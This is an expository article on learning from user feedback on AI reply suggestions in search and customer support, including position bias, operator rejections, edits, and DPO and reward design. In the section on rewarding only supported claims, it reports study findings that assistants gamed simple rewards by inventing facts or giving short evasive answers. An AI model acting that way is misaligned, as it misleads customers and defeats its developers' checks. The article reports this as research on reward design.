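The early evidence came from web search. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. In the 29 usable recordings, students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google's order.

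The researchers secretly changed the order of search results for some members of a second group, of whom 16 gave usable recordings. Six students saw Google's normal ranking, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. Judges who hadn't taken part rated how promising the results looked. In the swapped condition, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked it alone 15 times and the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked the first alone 10 times and the second alone 7 times. When the judges rated the two equal, students in the normal and swapped conditions together clicked the first alone 20 times and the second alone 4 times.

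Joachims and colleagues concluded that people trusted the search engine's ranking, an effect they named trust bias. But in their recordings, students in the first group who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. Some of the others may have clicked the top result because it was the first that seemed good enough, as in the cascade model, rather than because they trusted the ranking. Reversing the order of the results moved the average rank of the clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did go further down the page when the top results were poor.

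Autocomplete, in which a search engine suggests ways to finish a query as the user types, is closer to reply suggestion. In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (2014), Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues examined 1.6 million Bing queries and found that people used lower suggestions less. They said that strong position bias could explain this, but the better suggestions were usually at the top, so the log couldn't show whether position was the cause.

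In *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* (2014), Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues tested whether people use the top suggestion because of its quality. They gave 25 people 14 search tasks each, showing the suggestions in the search engine's own order for some tasks and in random order for others. Nobody noticed the difference. People used the top suggestion in 16.3% of searches with the normal order and 16.9% with the random order, and looked at it for an average of 555 and 524 milliseconds respectively. If they had chosen it for its quality, randomising the order should have reduced its use.

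Those percentages amount to about 27 searches in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People also seemed to use suggestions less when the order was random. The estimated rate fell from 29% to 19%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Apparently they didn't make up for the poor order by reading further down. Order may affect reply suggestions differently, because completions of a half-typed query all start with the same letters and often mean similar things, whereas replies can have opposite meanings, and few people would send a yes when they meant no.

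Few studies directly measure how display order affects which reply suggestion people take, and Smart Reply's split is not a substitute for such a measurement. A company could measure the effect fairly easily by swapping the order of its first two replies in a small random share of messages.

### Buttons, lists and drafts

The nearest published comparison to three reply buttons comes from Bing, which sometimes responds to a search with a question and a row of up to five short answers to click. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) found 46,573 queries for which Bing had shown different people the same answers with two neighbours swapped. They counted how often an answer had a higher click rate when it was further left, which should happen about half the time if there is no position bias.

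| Answers in the row | 1st and 2nd swapped | 2nd and 3rd swapped | 3rd and 4th swapped | 4th and 5th swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 56% | – | – | – |
| Three | 56% | 58% | – | – |
| Four | 47% | 58% | 56% | – |
| Five | 49% | 52% | 54% | 50% |

When three suggestions are shown, people modestly favor those further left. The table shows how often a suggestion did better after moving left, but not how much better. Because the swapped pairs came from ordinary logs, the people who saw one order may have differed from those who saw the other.

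Zamani and colleagues then tested how well different models predicted the click rates after a swap. For three answers, a model with no position bias had a cross-entropy error of 0.0578, where the best possible was 0.0100. The position-based model, at 0.0544, and the cascade model, at 0.0551, were hardly better. A regression that also accounted for the buttons' relative widths reached 0.0336. People can take in a few short answers at a glance, so reading order matters less than it does on a page of search results.

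The position-based model is a reasonable start for three reply buttons if the analyst adds the width of each button. Cascade reading seems unlikely when the replies are as short as "Yes, I can." Width could matter a good deal for Smart Reply, because "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." takes up far more of the screen than the replies beside it. This difference can't be recovered from a log that records only the order of the buttons.

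A vertical list of support replies takes longer to read, and the cascade model is more plausible there. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is a useful comparison because its users also choose among blocks of text. In August 2009 it switched from listing tied answers oldest first to ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared choices before and after the change. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random, and the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. An earlier study of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

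Even for lists, the strict cascade model is too simple. It assumes that people read downwards and stop at the first good result, but the students in the 2005 study looked at the second result before clicking the first more than half the time. Under the model, they should also have always looked at the first result before clicking the third. The eye tracker recorded this only 74% of the time, though it missed some glances. An analyst of support logs could start from the cascade model, allow for some skipping and looking ahead, and add an offset for trust in the ranker. Trust deserves particular attention because operators use the same ranker all day and can learn how often its first reply is right.

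When the system shows only one draft, there is no display order to correct for. The operator may still not read the draft properly, or may accept it because the system wrote it. Swapping can't measure either effect, because there is nothing to swap, but a company could vary where the draft appears. Li and Feit simulated a similar change for phone keyboards by moving the top word suggestion from the list into the text field. The simulated typists kept looking at the list at first, then learned to ignore it almost entirely. Li and Feit have not yet tested the design on people.

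## When a person writes their own reply instead

When an operator writes her own reply, most logs record only that she took no suggestion, and her reason may have had nothing to do with the content of the suggestions. Overrides may therefore not be the most informative part of the log, even though each one comes with a reply that she did want to send.

### What "not accepted" can mean

If the support software suggests a tracking link for the missing parcel and the operator doesn't send it, an analyst would have to choose among at least seven explanations.

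| What happened | In the parcel example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't read it | She was busy with two other customers | Eye tracking, or the number of open chats |
| It arrived too late | She had already typed half a reply | The times of display and first keystroke |
| No reply was needed | The customer wrote "never mind, it's here" | The chat ends without another message |
| It was wrong | The customer was asking about a refund | Someone reading the chat |
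| It was right, but not in her style | She sent the same link with a warmer opening | Comparing her reply with the suggestion |
| It was right, but she did something optional first | She confirmed the address, then sent the link | Her next few actions |
| The software couldn't have known | The customer had sent a photo of a delivery card | A list of what the software received |

A training program that counts every rejection as the model's mistake labels only two of these cases correctly, and the model could not have avoided the mistake in the photo case.

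Some software is designed to record several of these events as the same thing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor plugin whose reports train a model directly. The plugin reports an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if she edits something else or ten seconds pass. It therefore reports a rejection both when she spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion and when she has left her desk.

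Rejections also depend on the person. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 support operators with less than a year's experience. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. 17.9% of the operators never used a suggestion, while 6.2% used one in every chat. Some of them may have handled only a few chats, but the quality of the suggestions is unlikely to explain such a wide range. An analyst learns nothing about a particular suggestion when an operator who never uses them ignores it.

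Operators with more chats open at once used the assistant less, perhaps because they had no time to read its suggestions. Operators used it more over the four weeks, and nearly all of the increase was in suggestions they sent unedited. Some early rejections may therefore show only that the operator wasn't used to the tool yet.

### What two companies found in their rejections

Lu and colleagues read 200 of the rejected turns from the Amazon trial to learn why operators had rejected the suggestions. In 24% of them, the customer's problem was outside what the models had learned to handle. For example, a customer might want to cancel a subscription or a gift card, but the models had learned to handle physical orders. Another 4% needed a transfer to a specialist. In 7%, the customer had gone quiet and the operator wanted to ask whether they were still there. The models couldn't suggest this at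 the right time because they received no information about how long anyone had been silent.

In 16% of the rejected turns, the operator sent a message that meant the same as a suggestion but was worded differently. A reply with the right content may still be unsuitable because of its wording, such as a cheerful reply to bad news. *I Can't Reply with That* (2021) reports interviews in which people described problematic email suggestions that were too positive, assumed someone's gender or had the wrong level of politeness.

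Lu and colleagues thought that operators could have avoided another 34% of the rejections by sending several messages in a row. The models often suggested fillers such as "Thanks, just a moment", which operators rejected to write something that moved the case forward. Lu and colleagues reasoned that sending the filler would have done no harm and would have given the model another chance to suggest something useful. Their complaint is reasonable if the aim is a high acceptance rate, but operators would have been sending empty messages in the hope of a better suggestion, and they evidently preferred to get on with the customer's problem. These rejections may be better evidence of what operators wanted than most of the others in the sample.

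With only 200 turns, the 34% has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. A larger study comes from T-Tech, which builds support software for a bank. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests the operator's next action, which may be sending a message, clicking a button or ending the chat. The system carries out harmless steps itself, such as opening a screen, but needs the operator's approval for anything that affects the customer. Because the operator has to approve the action or do something else, an unread suggestion is less likely to be mistaken for a rejected one.

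Over one week, operators accepted 91.7% of suggested transfers to a colleague, 86.7% of suggested clicks and 84.8% of suggestions to close the chat, but only 50.8% of suggested messages. Borovkov and colleagues attribute the gap to the importance of tone, wording and company policy in free text. There are also many good ways to write a message but only one way to close a chat, so an operator who agrees with the software about what to do next may still want to choose her own words. T-Tech counts some edited messages as rejections, whereas Amazon counted edited messages as acceptances, so the 50.8% isn't comparable with Amazon's acceptance rates.

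To find out why operators refused, Borovkov and colleagues sorted all 9,370 rejected actions from a four-day period into seven groups by what the software had suggested and what the operator did instead. Annotators then read 100 examples from each group and recorded the reason for each rejection. The researchers scaled up these results to estimate the reasons for the whole set.

| Reason for rejection | Estimated share | Examples |
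|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 43.2% | Opening the wrong screen, closing the chat too early, answering one of two questions |
| The suggestion was acceptable | 37.2% | The operator softened the wording, made an optional check or followed another permitted procedure |
| The system lacked information or abilities | 6.9% | A customer's image, a necessary phone call, an outage that only staff knew about |
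| Other | 12.7% | Many rare causes |

The 37.2% is much higher than Amazon's 16%, but it covers more because it includes optional steps as well as differences of style. Operators in the Amazon trial had no way to express optional steps through the suggestion list.

Model errors and missing information are also harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. T-Tech's software shortens long conversations before passing them to the model, which sometimes removes an important message or earlier action. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that problems of this kind could account for up to 26% of all rejections. If so, missing information may explain as many as a third of all rejections.

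In a minority of rejections, the operator wrote a different message in place of the suggested one. The software suggested a message and the operator chose to send one in only 27% of the cases, including those in which she edited the suggestion. In 42%, the software suggested a message and the operator did something other than write, such as opening a procedure. Many of these suggestions may have been premature rather than badly written, and comparing them with the message the operator eventually sent would not show this.

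Borovkov and colleagues recommend replacing the accept-or-reject record with graded labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits" or "missing verification", and giving operators more guidance on when to accept. This guidance would make the labels more consistent, partly by teaching operators not to act on their own preferences. That would help a company check whether its model is correct, but it would remove the evidence an analyst needs to learn how operators like to write.

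### Asking operators for their reasons

The obvious alternative is to ask the operators, as Airbnb did with 40 who answered customers through a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 5,000 cases in which an operator compared two suggested replies shown in random order, recorded whether they would use one, and explained why in their own words. Reviewers, some human experts and one a language model, checked these answers against what the operator sent.

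The agreement score for the decision to use a reply was 0.775, where 1 would mean that the reviewers found no conflicts. In one kind of conflict, an operator rejected a suggestion because of its formatting and then used the same formatting in her own reply. Her complaint may have been sincere, but it can't have been her only reason for writing her own.

This step took operators a median of just under a minute, which would be a long time for someone handling several live chats. But Airbnb could postpone the questions until after the conversation. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, the decisions and reasons operators recorded afterward agreed with their replies about as often as those they recorded during the conversation.

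### What a rejection can teach

Even without knowing why people rejected its suggestions, a system can use the rejections to learn when not to show one. A suggestion that nobody takes wastes the reader's attention whether it was wrong, late or not to her taste. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a filter that GitHub Copilot was using in 2022. The filter computed a score from eleven features, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guessed that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. For their own product, they preferred to train the suggestion model to avoid bad suggestions rather than filter them out afterwards.

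T-Tech uses rejections to help make a similar decision with more at stake, whether the software may act without asking. Borovkov and colleagues trained a second model, called a critic, to predict from the state of the case and the suggested action whether an operator would accept. The software carries out an action that affects the customer only if the critic's score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that operators would have accepted, for example, at least 90% of the actions that pass it. On old records, operators had accepted 74.7% of the actions the critic approved, compared with 70.8% when the researchers used the suggestion model's own confidence instead.

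In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators spent 139 seconds of active time per customer with the complete system, compared with 227 seconds in a fully human service. The system handled 45% of sessions without an operator, and blind ratings of quality showed no significant difference between the two services. The critic was trained on the same noisy rejections, but the noise does limited harm here because, if the critic blocks a good message of a kind that operators tend to reword, an operator handles the case instead.

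#### Using a refusal to choose the next draft

Rejections are harder to use than clicks for deciding what to suggest instead, because a click picks out one reply while a rejection rules out at most the few on the screen. In *Enhancing AI Assisted Writing with One-Shot Implicit Negative Feedback*, Towle and Zhou (2024) describe Nifty, a system that makes use of a single rejection. It is for someone who ignores three short suggestions and then turns to an AI writing tool for a draft.

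Nifty relies on intents, which are labels for what a reply does, such as confirming a booking or reporting that it failed. One model, the classifier, estimates which intent the person is likely to want, excluding the intents of the suggestions she ignored. The most likely remaining intent, *c*, then steers the writing model as it produces the draft *r* one token at a time in answer to message *m*:

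$$\hat p(r_t \mid m, r_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{writer}}(r_t \mid m, r_{<t}) \; p_{\text{classifier}}(c \mid m, r_{\le t}).$$

The first factor is the writing model's ordinary probability for the next token $r_t$, given the draft so far. The second is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished reply will have intent *c* if the draft continues with that token. A token gets a high score if it is both natural and likely to lead to the intended kind of reply.

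Towle and Zhou tested Nifty on two public collections of dialogues. With one of their writing models, Nifty raised the share of drafts with the right intent from 28.1% to 53.2% on the first collection and from 16.4% to 28.5% on the second, which has many more intents. They also tried a version without intent labels that steered the draft using only the fact that the person had rejected the suggestions. It reached 49.6% on the first collection but only 12.7% on the second, which was worse than no steering. A rejection alone apparently gave too little information to steer the draft when there were many possible intents.

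The user in these tests was simulated and rejected all three suggestions exactly when none had the same intent as the real reply. Towle and Zhou acknowledge that real people may also reject suggestions because of formality, their own writing style or their attitude to AI-written text. T-Tech's results suggest that they often do.

A short calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the software thinks there is a 70% chance that one of its three suggestions has the intent the operator wants. If she behaves like the simulated user, her refusal reduces that chance to zero. Now suppose she always refuses when the intent is missing but also refuses 30% of the time when it is present, because of the wording. After a refusal, the chance that one of the suggestions had the right intent is

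$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 41\%.$$

Nifty would exclude all three intents anyway, so in about four cases in ten it would steer the draft away from what the operator wanted to say. If she never takes suggestions, her refusal carries no information and the chance stays at 70%. Towle and Zhou suggest training on real clicks instead of simulated ones, which would let a system learn how often such refusals occur.

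#### Training on what the operator did instead

A person who rejects a suggestion often also supplies the answer they wanted. At T-Tech, when an operator rejected the software's suggested action and did something else, the software saved the operator's action as a correction. Borovkov and colleagues collected a week of these corrections, mixed them in different proportions with ordinary records of operators at work, and trained a model to copy the operator's next action. They then tested it on ordinary cases and on 2,500 cases in which operators had rejected the software's suggestion.

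| Ordinary records | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | None | 71.3% | 14.9% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.1% | 25.7% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.1% | 17.6% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.8% | 21.8% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 25.7% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary records raised accuracy on rejected cases by almost 11 points and left accuracy on ordinary cases nearly unchanged. With 100,000 ordinary records, accuracy on rejected cases also rose steadily as corrections were added. Accuracy on these cases remained low, but 100% would be an unreasonable target. The test counts an action as correct only if it matches the operator's, and operators sometimes rejected acceptable actions because they felt like making an extra check.

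Corrections can also serve as preferences. The operator rejected action $a^-$ in situation $s$ and performed action $a^+$, so a training program can treat $a^+$ as the better of the two. Borovkov and colleagues tried two methods of this kind. The better known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right),$$

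where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls when the correction becomes more likely and also when the rejected action becomes less likely.

Preference training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases from 76.0% to 70.0% with DPO and to 68.7% with anchored preference optimisation. The study's appendix lists several likely reasons.

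Many of the rejected actions were acceptable. If an operator rejects a good message because she wants a softer one, training the model to copy her version gives it one more good example. Preference training also makes the model less likely to write the original message, although nothing was wrong with it.

The pairs also came only from situations where an operator had intervened, so training on them shifted the model away from ordinary work. But when the researchers trained the model to copy corrections, they mixed in many ordinary records. The results therefore don't show that preference training would fail on more balanced data.

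Another reason is that operators made the same few substitutions repeatedly. They often clicked a button where the software had suggested sending a message, so the model could reduce its loss by clicking more in general, without learning when a click was appropriate.

The last difficulty is that when an operator overrides the software, the records don't show what would have happened if it had continued. The software might have sent a message first and looked up the account afterwards, while the operator did these things in the opposite order. A step-by-step comparison would count the software as wrong, even though both routes might have solved the problem. Borovkov and colleagues propose comparing complete sequences of actions, but they would need a simulated support system in which the software could finish its sequence.

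### Why copying an operator can teach a model to make things up

In one of Towle and Zhou's examples, a customer asks for a hotel room for two people for three nights. Two of the ignored suggestions said that the booking had failed, so Nifty inferred that it had succeeded and generated "Your booking was successful." This matched the operator's real reply. The operator presumably knew that the booking had gone through, but Nifty had no access to the booking system and only had an indication of what she was likely to say.

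The same problem affects any model trained to copy people who know more than it does. Let $m$ be everything the software can see, and let $h$ be what only the operator can see, such as an internal record or the result of a phone call. She chooses her reply $r$ using both. A model trained on many such replies, but without $h$, learns the average

$$\hat\pi(r \mid m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\, \pi(r \mid m, h).$$

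Suppose operators phone the courier whenever a parcel goes missing. They learn that it is at the depot in 60% of cases and lost in 40%, and they tell the customer. A model that copies their replies in these proportions says "at the depot" 60% of the time, wherever the parcel is, and is wrong in 48% of chats, even though every reply in its training data was true. More data of the same kind would make its estimate of the 60% more accurate but wouldn't reduce these errors. The honest reply would be that it doesn't know and will ask the courier, but operators don't write that because they have already phoned.

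#### How much the operators knew

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem in T-Tech's records. The team was building an assistant to answer questions about a programme that pays customers for inviting friends. A checking program called Walker, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, split 2,760 old operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each claim with the two sources the assistant would be able to consult, a collection of product rules and recorded customer data. These were ordinary support replies rather than overrides of a suggestion, but an operator who overrides a suggestion can draw on the same extra knowledge.

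Walker found full support for 74.8% of the claims. About half of the roughly 2,190 others depended on missing or unclear customer records. About 580 concerned general rules that weren't in the collection, and about 480 concerned procedure, such as when the support team would respond. A reply usually contains several claims, and only 54.8% of the replies passed without any unresolved claim or question.

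Stoianov and colleagues had made Walker strict so that it would miss few gaps. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of the claims it flagged were real gaps. If those rates held for all 8,680 claims, about 18% or 19% would lack full support, rather than 25%. Some of the remaining claims would be operators' mistakes, but the researchers inspected examples by hand and found that such errors affected at most about 5%.

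#### Rewarding only what the software can support

As a remedy, Stoianov and colleagues had a language model delete the unsupported claims from the operators' replies, keeping their style, and trained an assistant on the results. Its responses addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for an assistant trained to copy complete examples by GPT-5.5, a stronger model that worked with the same tools. The deleted claims may often have been the ones that answered the question. In the parcel example, removing what the courier said on the phone would leave an accurate reply that doesn't tell the customer where the parcel is.

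They then changed what the operator's reply was for. The assistant no longer had to reproduce it. Instead, it wrote eight responses to each conversation, a judging model scored them, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Leaving out a bonus for looking things up and penalties for breaking rules or writing too much, the score was

$$R = p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c).$$

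Here $p$ is the share of the assistant's claims supported by evidence it looked up during that conversation. Coverage, $c$, is the share of the operator's verified claims that the assistant's response includes. The researchers reduced $c$ if the response didn't address what the customer wanted.

Suppose an operator told the customer that the parcel left the warehouse on Monday, that the shop refunds parcels missing for ten days, and that the courier had promised delivery on Friday. The assistant can check the first two claims but not the third. If it looks up both facts and repeats all three claims, $p$ is two-thirds and $c$ is 1, so it scores 0.67. If it leaves out the courier's promise, it scores 1. If it mentions only the refund rule, it scores 0.65. To copy the operator, the assistant would have to include the courier's promise, which this reward penalises.

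Stoianov and colleagues compared several simpler rewards before choosing this one. For each reward, they measured how often a judging model flagged an answer for making an unsupported or distorted statement or for breaking a service rule, and how often the answer addressed the customer's need.

| What the reward measured | Answers flagged | Need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the assistant's own claims | 24.8% | 61.8% |
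| Coverage of all the operator's claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Support and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Support and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

When the reward measured only coverage, the assistant could invent facts without penalty, and most of its answers contained a fault. It could also score well with a short, evasive answer if the reward measured only support. Combining the two measures worked better. Counting only verified claims reduced the faults further, but it also lowered the share of responses that addressed the customer's need, so operators were helpful partly because they knew things the assistant couldn't check.

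Verifying claims didn't stop assistants from reciting facts from memory. Those trained with the combined reward nearly stopped consulting the product rules, so the researchers added the bonus for looking up the relevant sections. This reduced flagged answers from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling the bonus raised them to 30.7%, possibly because the assistant could then earn the maximum score with a less accurate answer.

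With the final reward, the judging model flagged 8.6% of the assistant's answers, compared with 13.6% for the assistant trained to copy GPT-5.5. Human assessors then read 800 live conversations for each assistant and found unsupported factual claims in 0.6% of the reward-trained assistant's answers and 5.0% of the other assistant's. But the reward-trained assistant addressed the customer's need less often in the offline test (71.5% against 80.4%). Stoianov and colleagues also tried rewarding it for matching operators' style, but that version resolved fewer live conversations without human help.

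The claims that Walker couldn't verify were also useful. In one reply, an operator said that a status would update within 96 hours, and Walker found no source for this. An editor added the rule to the collection so that the assistant could state it in future and cite the evidence. Airbnb gets similar information by asking operators to flag the knowledge they used that the software lacked. Unlike operators' reasons for rejecting a suggestion, missing knowledge is best recorded at once. Reviewers agreed with operators' reports of it 76.5% of the time when operators made them during the conversation, and 63.9% when they made them afterwards.

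## What edits to a suggestion reveal

An operator who edits a suggestion has read at least part of it and usually kept some of it, so an edit is easier to interpret than an override. If the log holds both the suggestion and the message she sent, an analyst can see which words she changed. Interpreting those changes, and the words she left unchanged, is harder.

### Edit cost

The usual measure of an edit is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program finds it by comparing the texts piece by piece. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ words of the suggestion and the first $j$ words of the final message, then

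$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+m\,\},$$

where $m$ is 0 if word $i$ of the suggestion matches word $j$ of the message and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the software suggests this reply about the missing parcel: "We can refund you if the parcel does not arrive by Friday." One operator knows the order isn't refundable and changes "can" to "cannot". Another sends "I'm so sorry about the wait. We can of course refund you if the parcel does not arrive by Friday. Thank you for bearing with us."

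| Edit | Words replaced | Words inserted | Edit cost | Cost per word of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can" becomes "cannot" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Warmer tone | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1.17 |

The suggestion scored as nearly perfect on this measure for the operator who had to reverse its meaning, but poorly for the operator who agreed with every word of it.

Researchers have tried to improve edit distance, mostly by making it track editing effort more closely. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, point out that standard distances do badly when someone moves a block of text. Moving a paragraph takes a few seconds, but Levenshtein distance counts it as deleting and retyping every word. Their alternative borrows a technique from file compression, which stores a repeated passage as a pointer to its earlier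 appearance, so a moved block adds little to the distance.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a weighted edit distance that counts factual corrections and changes of meaning more heavily than surface changes. The researchers tested it alongside other measures on logs of people revising AI-written text, using editing time as a stand-in for mental effort. The weighted distance had a 0.69 correlation with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for a compression-based measure.

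Editing time is a reasonable test of effort, but it doesn't reliably show how bad the suggestion was. Changing "can" to "cannot" takes about a second once the operator has spotted the mistake, so a measure that predicts editing time perfectly could still give that suggestion an excellent score.

Asking people what they think of a draft is a more direct way to check what their edits reveal. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people rate how well AI-written summaries suited a given audience, then edit them. The correlation between rating and edit distance was −0.32, so edit distance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in a person's ratings. They note that an unchanged summary may have been good, or its editor may not have made much effort. Light editing seems to be common even when the instructions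 are clear. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the first study's main analysis used whether writers had edited at all instead of the planned edit distance.

### What Amazon's operators changed

In the Amazon trial, operators sent between 34% and 46% of the suggestions they accepted without changing a word. This includes any replies in which they changed only capital letters or punctuation, which Lu and colleagues ignored. Another 17% to 29% of accepted suggestions had small edits, of up to about five words, and 28% to 45% had larger ones. Lu and colleagues chose that cutoff because smaller edits were more often stylistic, while larger ones more often changed the message. The refund example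 shows that a small edit can also change the message and a large one can be purely stylistic.

They read 100 of the larger edits and found four kinds:

- The operator replaced a filler, such as "Give me a moment", with something informative.
- She deleted extra information, which was sometimes wrong or redundant. This happened only with models that chose replies from a list of templates.
- She added information that the suggestion lacked. This happened only with models that wrote their own replies.
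- She replaced one filler with another.

Deletions suggest that templates should be shorter, while additions suggest that replies should be fuller. A count of edited words doesn't distinguish them, because deleting eight words and adding eight words give the same total. The trial also counted a suggestion as accepted when an operator replaced filler with an answer, although she had in effect written her own reply.

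For cancelled orders, Lu and colleagues tested each kind of model with and without facts about the customer, such as membership status and whether the order could still be cancelled. To their surprise, the facts raised acceptance but lowered the share of accepted replies that operators sent unchanged. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all suggestions sent unchanged, which points to a possible explanation.

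| Model | Messages based on a suggestion | Share of these sent unchanged | Share of all messages sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes replies, no customer facts | 74.7% | 45.5% | 34.0% |
| Writes replies, with customer facts | 80.1% | 39.0% | 31.2% |
| Chooses templates, no customer facts | 63.0% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Chooses templates, with customer facts | 76.3% | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The last column hardly changes for the template models. The added facts apparently made suggestions good enough to edit where operators would otherwise have written their own replies, but left the number of perfect suggestions about the same. A company that tracked only the share sent unchanged would have concluded that the facts made the model worse. Each test covered only about 70 to 120 customers, so the small fall for the models that write replies may be due to chance.

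### Three readings of an edit

Each edit produces a record of a message $x$, a suggestion $y$ and the final text $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on such records, each based on a different interpretation of what the operator did.

#### The final text as a demonstration

If the final text shows what a good reply looks like, the model should learn to write it. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

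$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i),$$

the average log probability of the final texts. The suggestion that the operator started from plays no part.

#### The final text as the better of two

An operator may improve a suggestion without making it good. In that case the edit shows only that she preferred $y'$ to $y$, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which T-Tech tried on its operators' corrections, can learn from the comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to training a separate model of people's preferences and then using reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation, which starts from an assumption about choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, or how good a reply is, then the probability that someone prefers $y'$ to $y$ is

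$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good replies each win half the time, and a larger gap in reward makes the better one win more often.

Developers want a model that earns high reward without drifting far from the original model $\pi_0$, since a model that drifts too far may start writing nonsense. If $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, the best model has an exact formula:

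$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

It multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute because it sums over every possible reply. But it is the same for $y$ and $y'$, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained gives the loss that T-Tech's researchers used, with $y'$ as the operator's correction and $y$ as the rejected action. Computing this loss takes only four probabilities, one for each text under each model.

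#### The edit cost as a penalty

The amount of editing can also serve as a penalty on the suggestion. Nobody has edited the new replies that a model writes during training, so a second model first has to learn to predict the edit cost $\hat c(x,y)$ from past edits. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\hat c(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

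the expected cost plus the price of drifting from $\pi_0$. The predictor may be wildly optimistic about replies unlike any in the log. In their analysis, Misra and colleagues therefore assume the highest cost that is still consistent with the data.

#### How the readings differ in practice

The faults of edit cost matter most for reinforcement learning, which would penalise the suggestion with the wrong refund policy one-fourteenth as much as the one that lacked an apology. Fine-tuning and DPO don't use edit cost.

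The three methods also treat unchanged suggestions differently. Fine-tuning copies them as good examples, and reinforcement learning gives them a penalty of zero. DPO compares the suggestion with the final text. When the two are identical, they get the same reward whatever the model does, so it learns nothing from them. DPO would therefore ignore between a third and almost half of the suggestions that Amazon's operators accepted.

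Small edits also cause problems for DPO. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two texts' probabilities, so it can fall while both texts become less likely. If training halves the probability of the operator's version and reduces the suggestion's to a tenth of what it was, the ratio grows fivefold and the loss improves, but the model is less likely to write what she sent. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that pushing the rejected text's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred text. The risk is greatest when the two texts differ little, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), and a suggestion and its edited version are typically similar. A variant called DPO-Positive adds a penalty if the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

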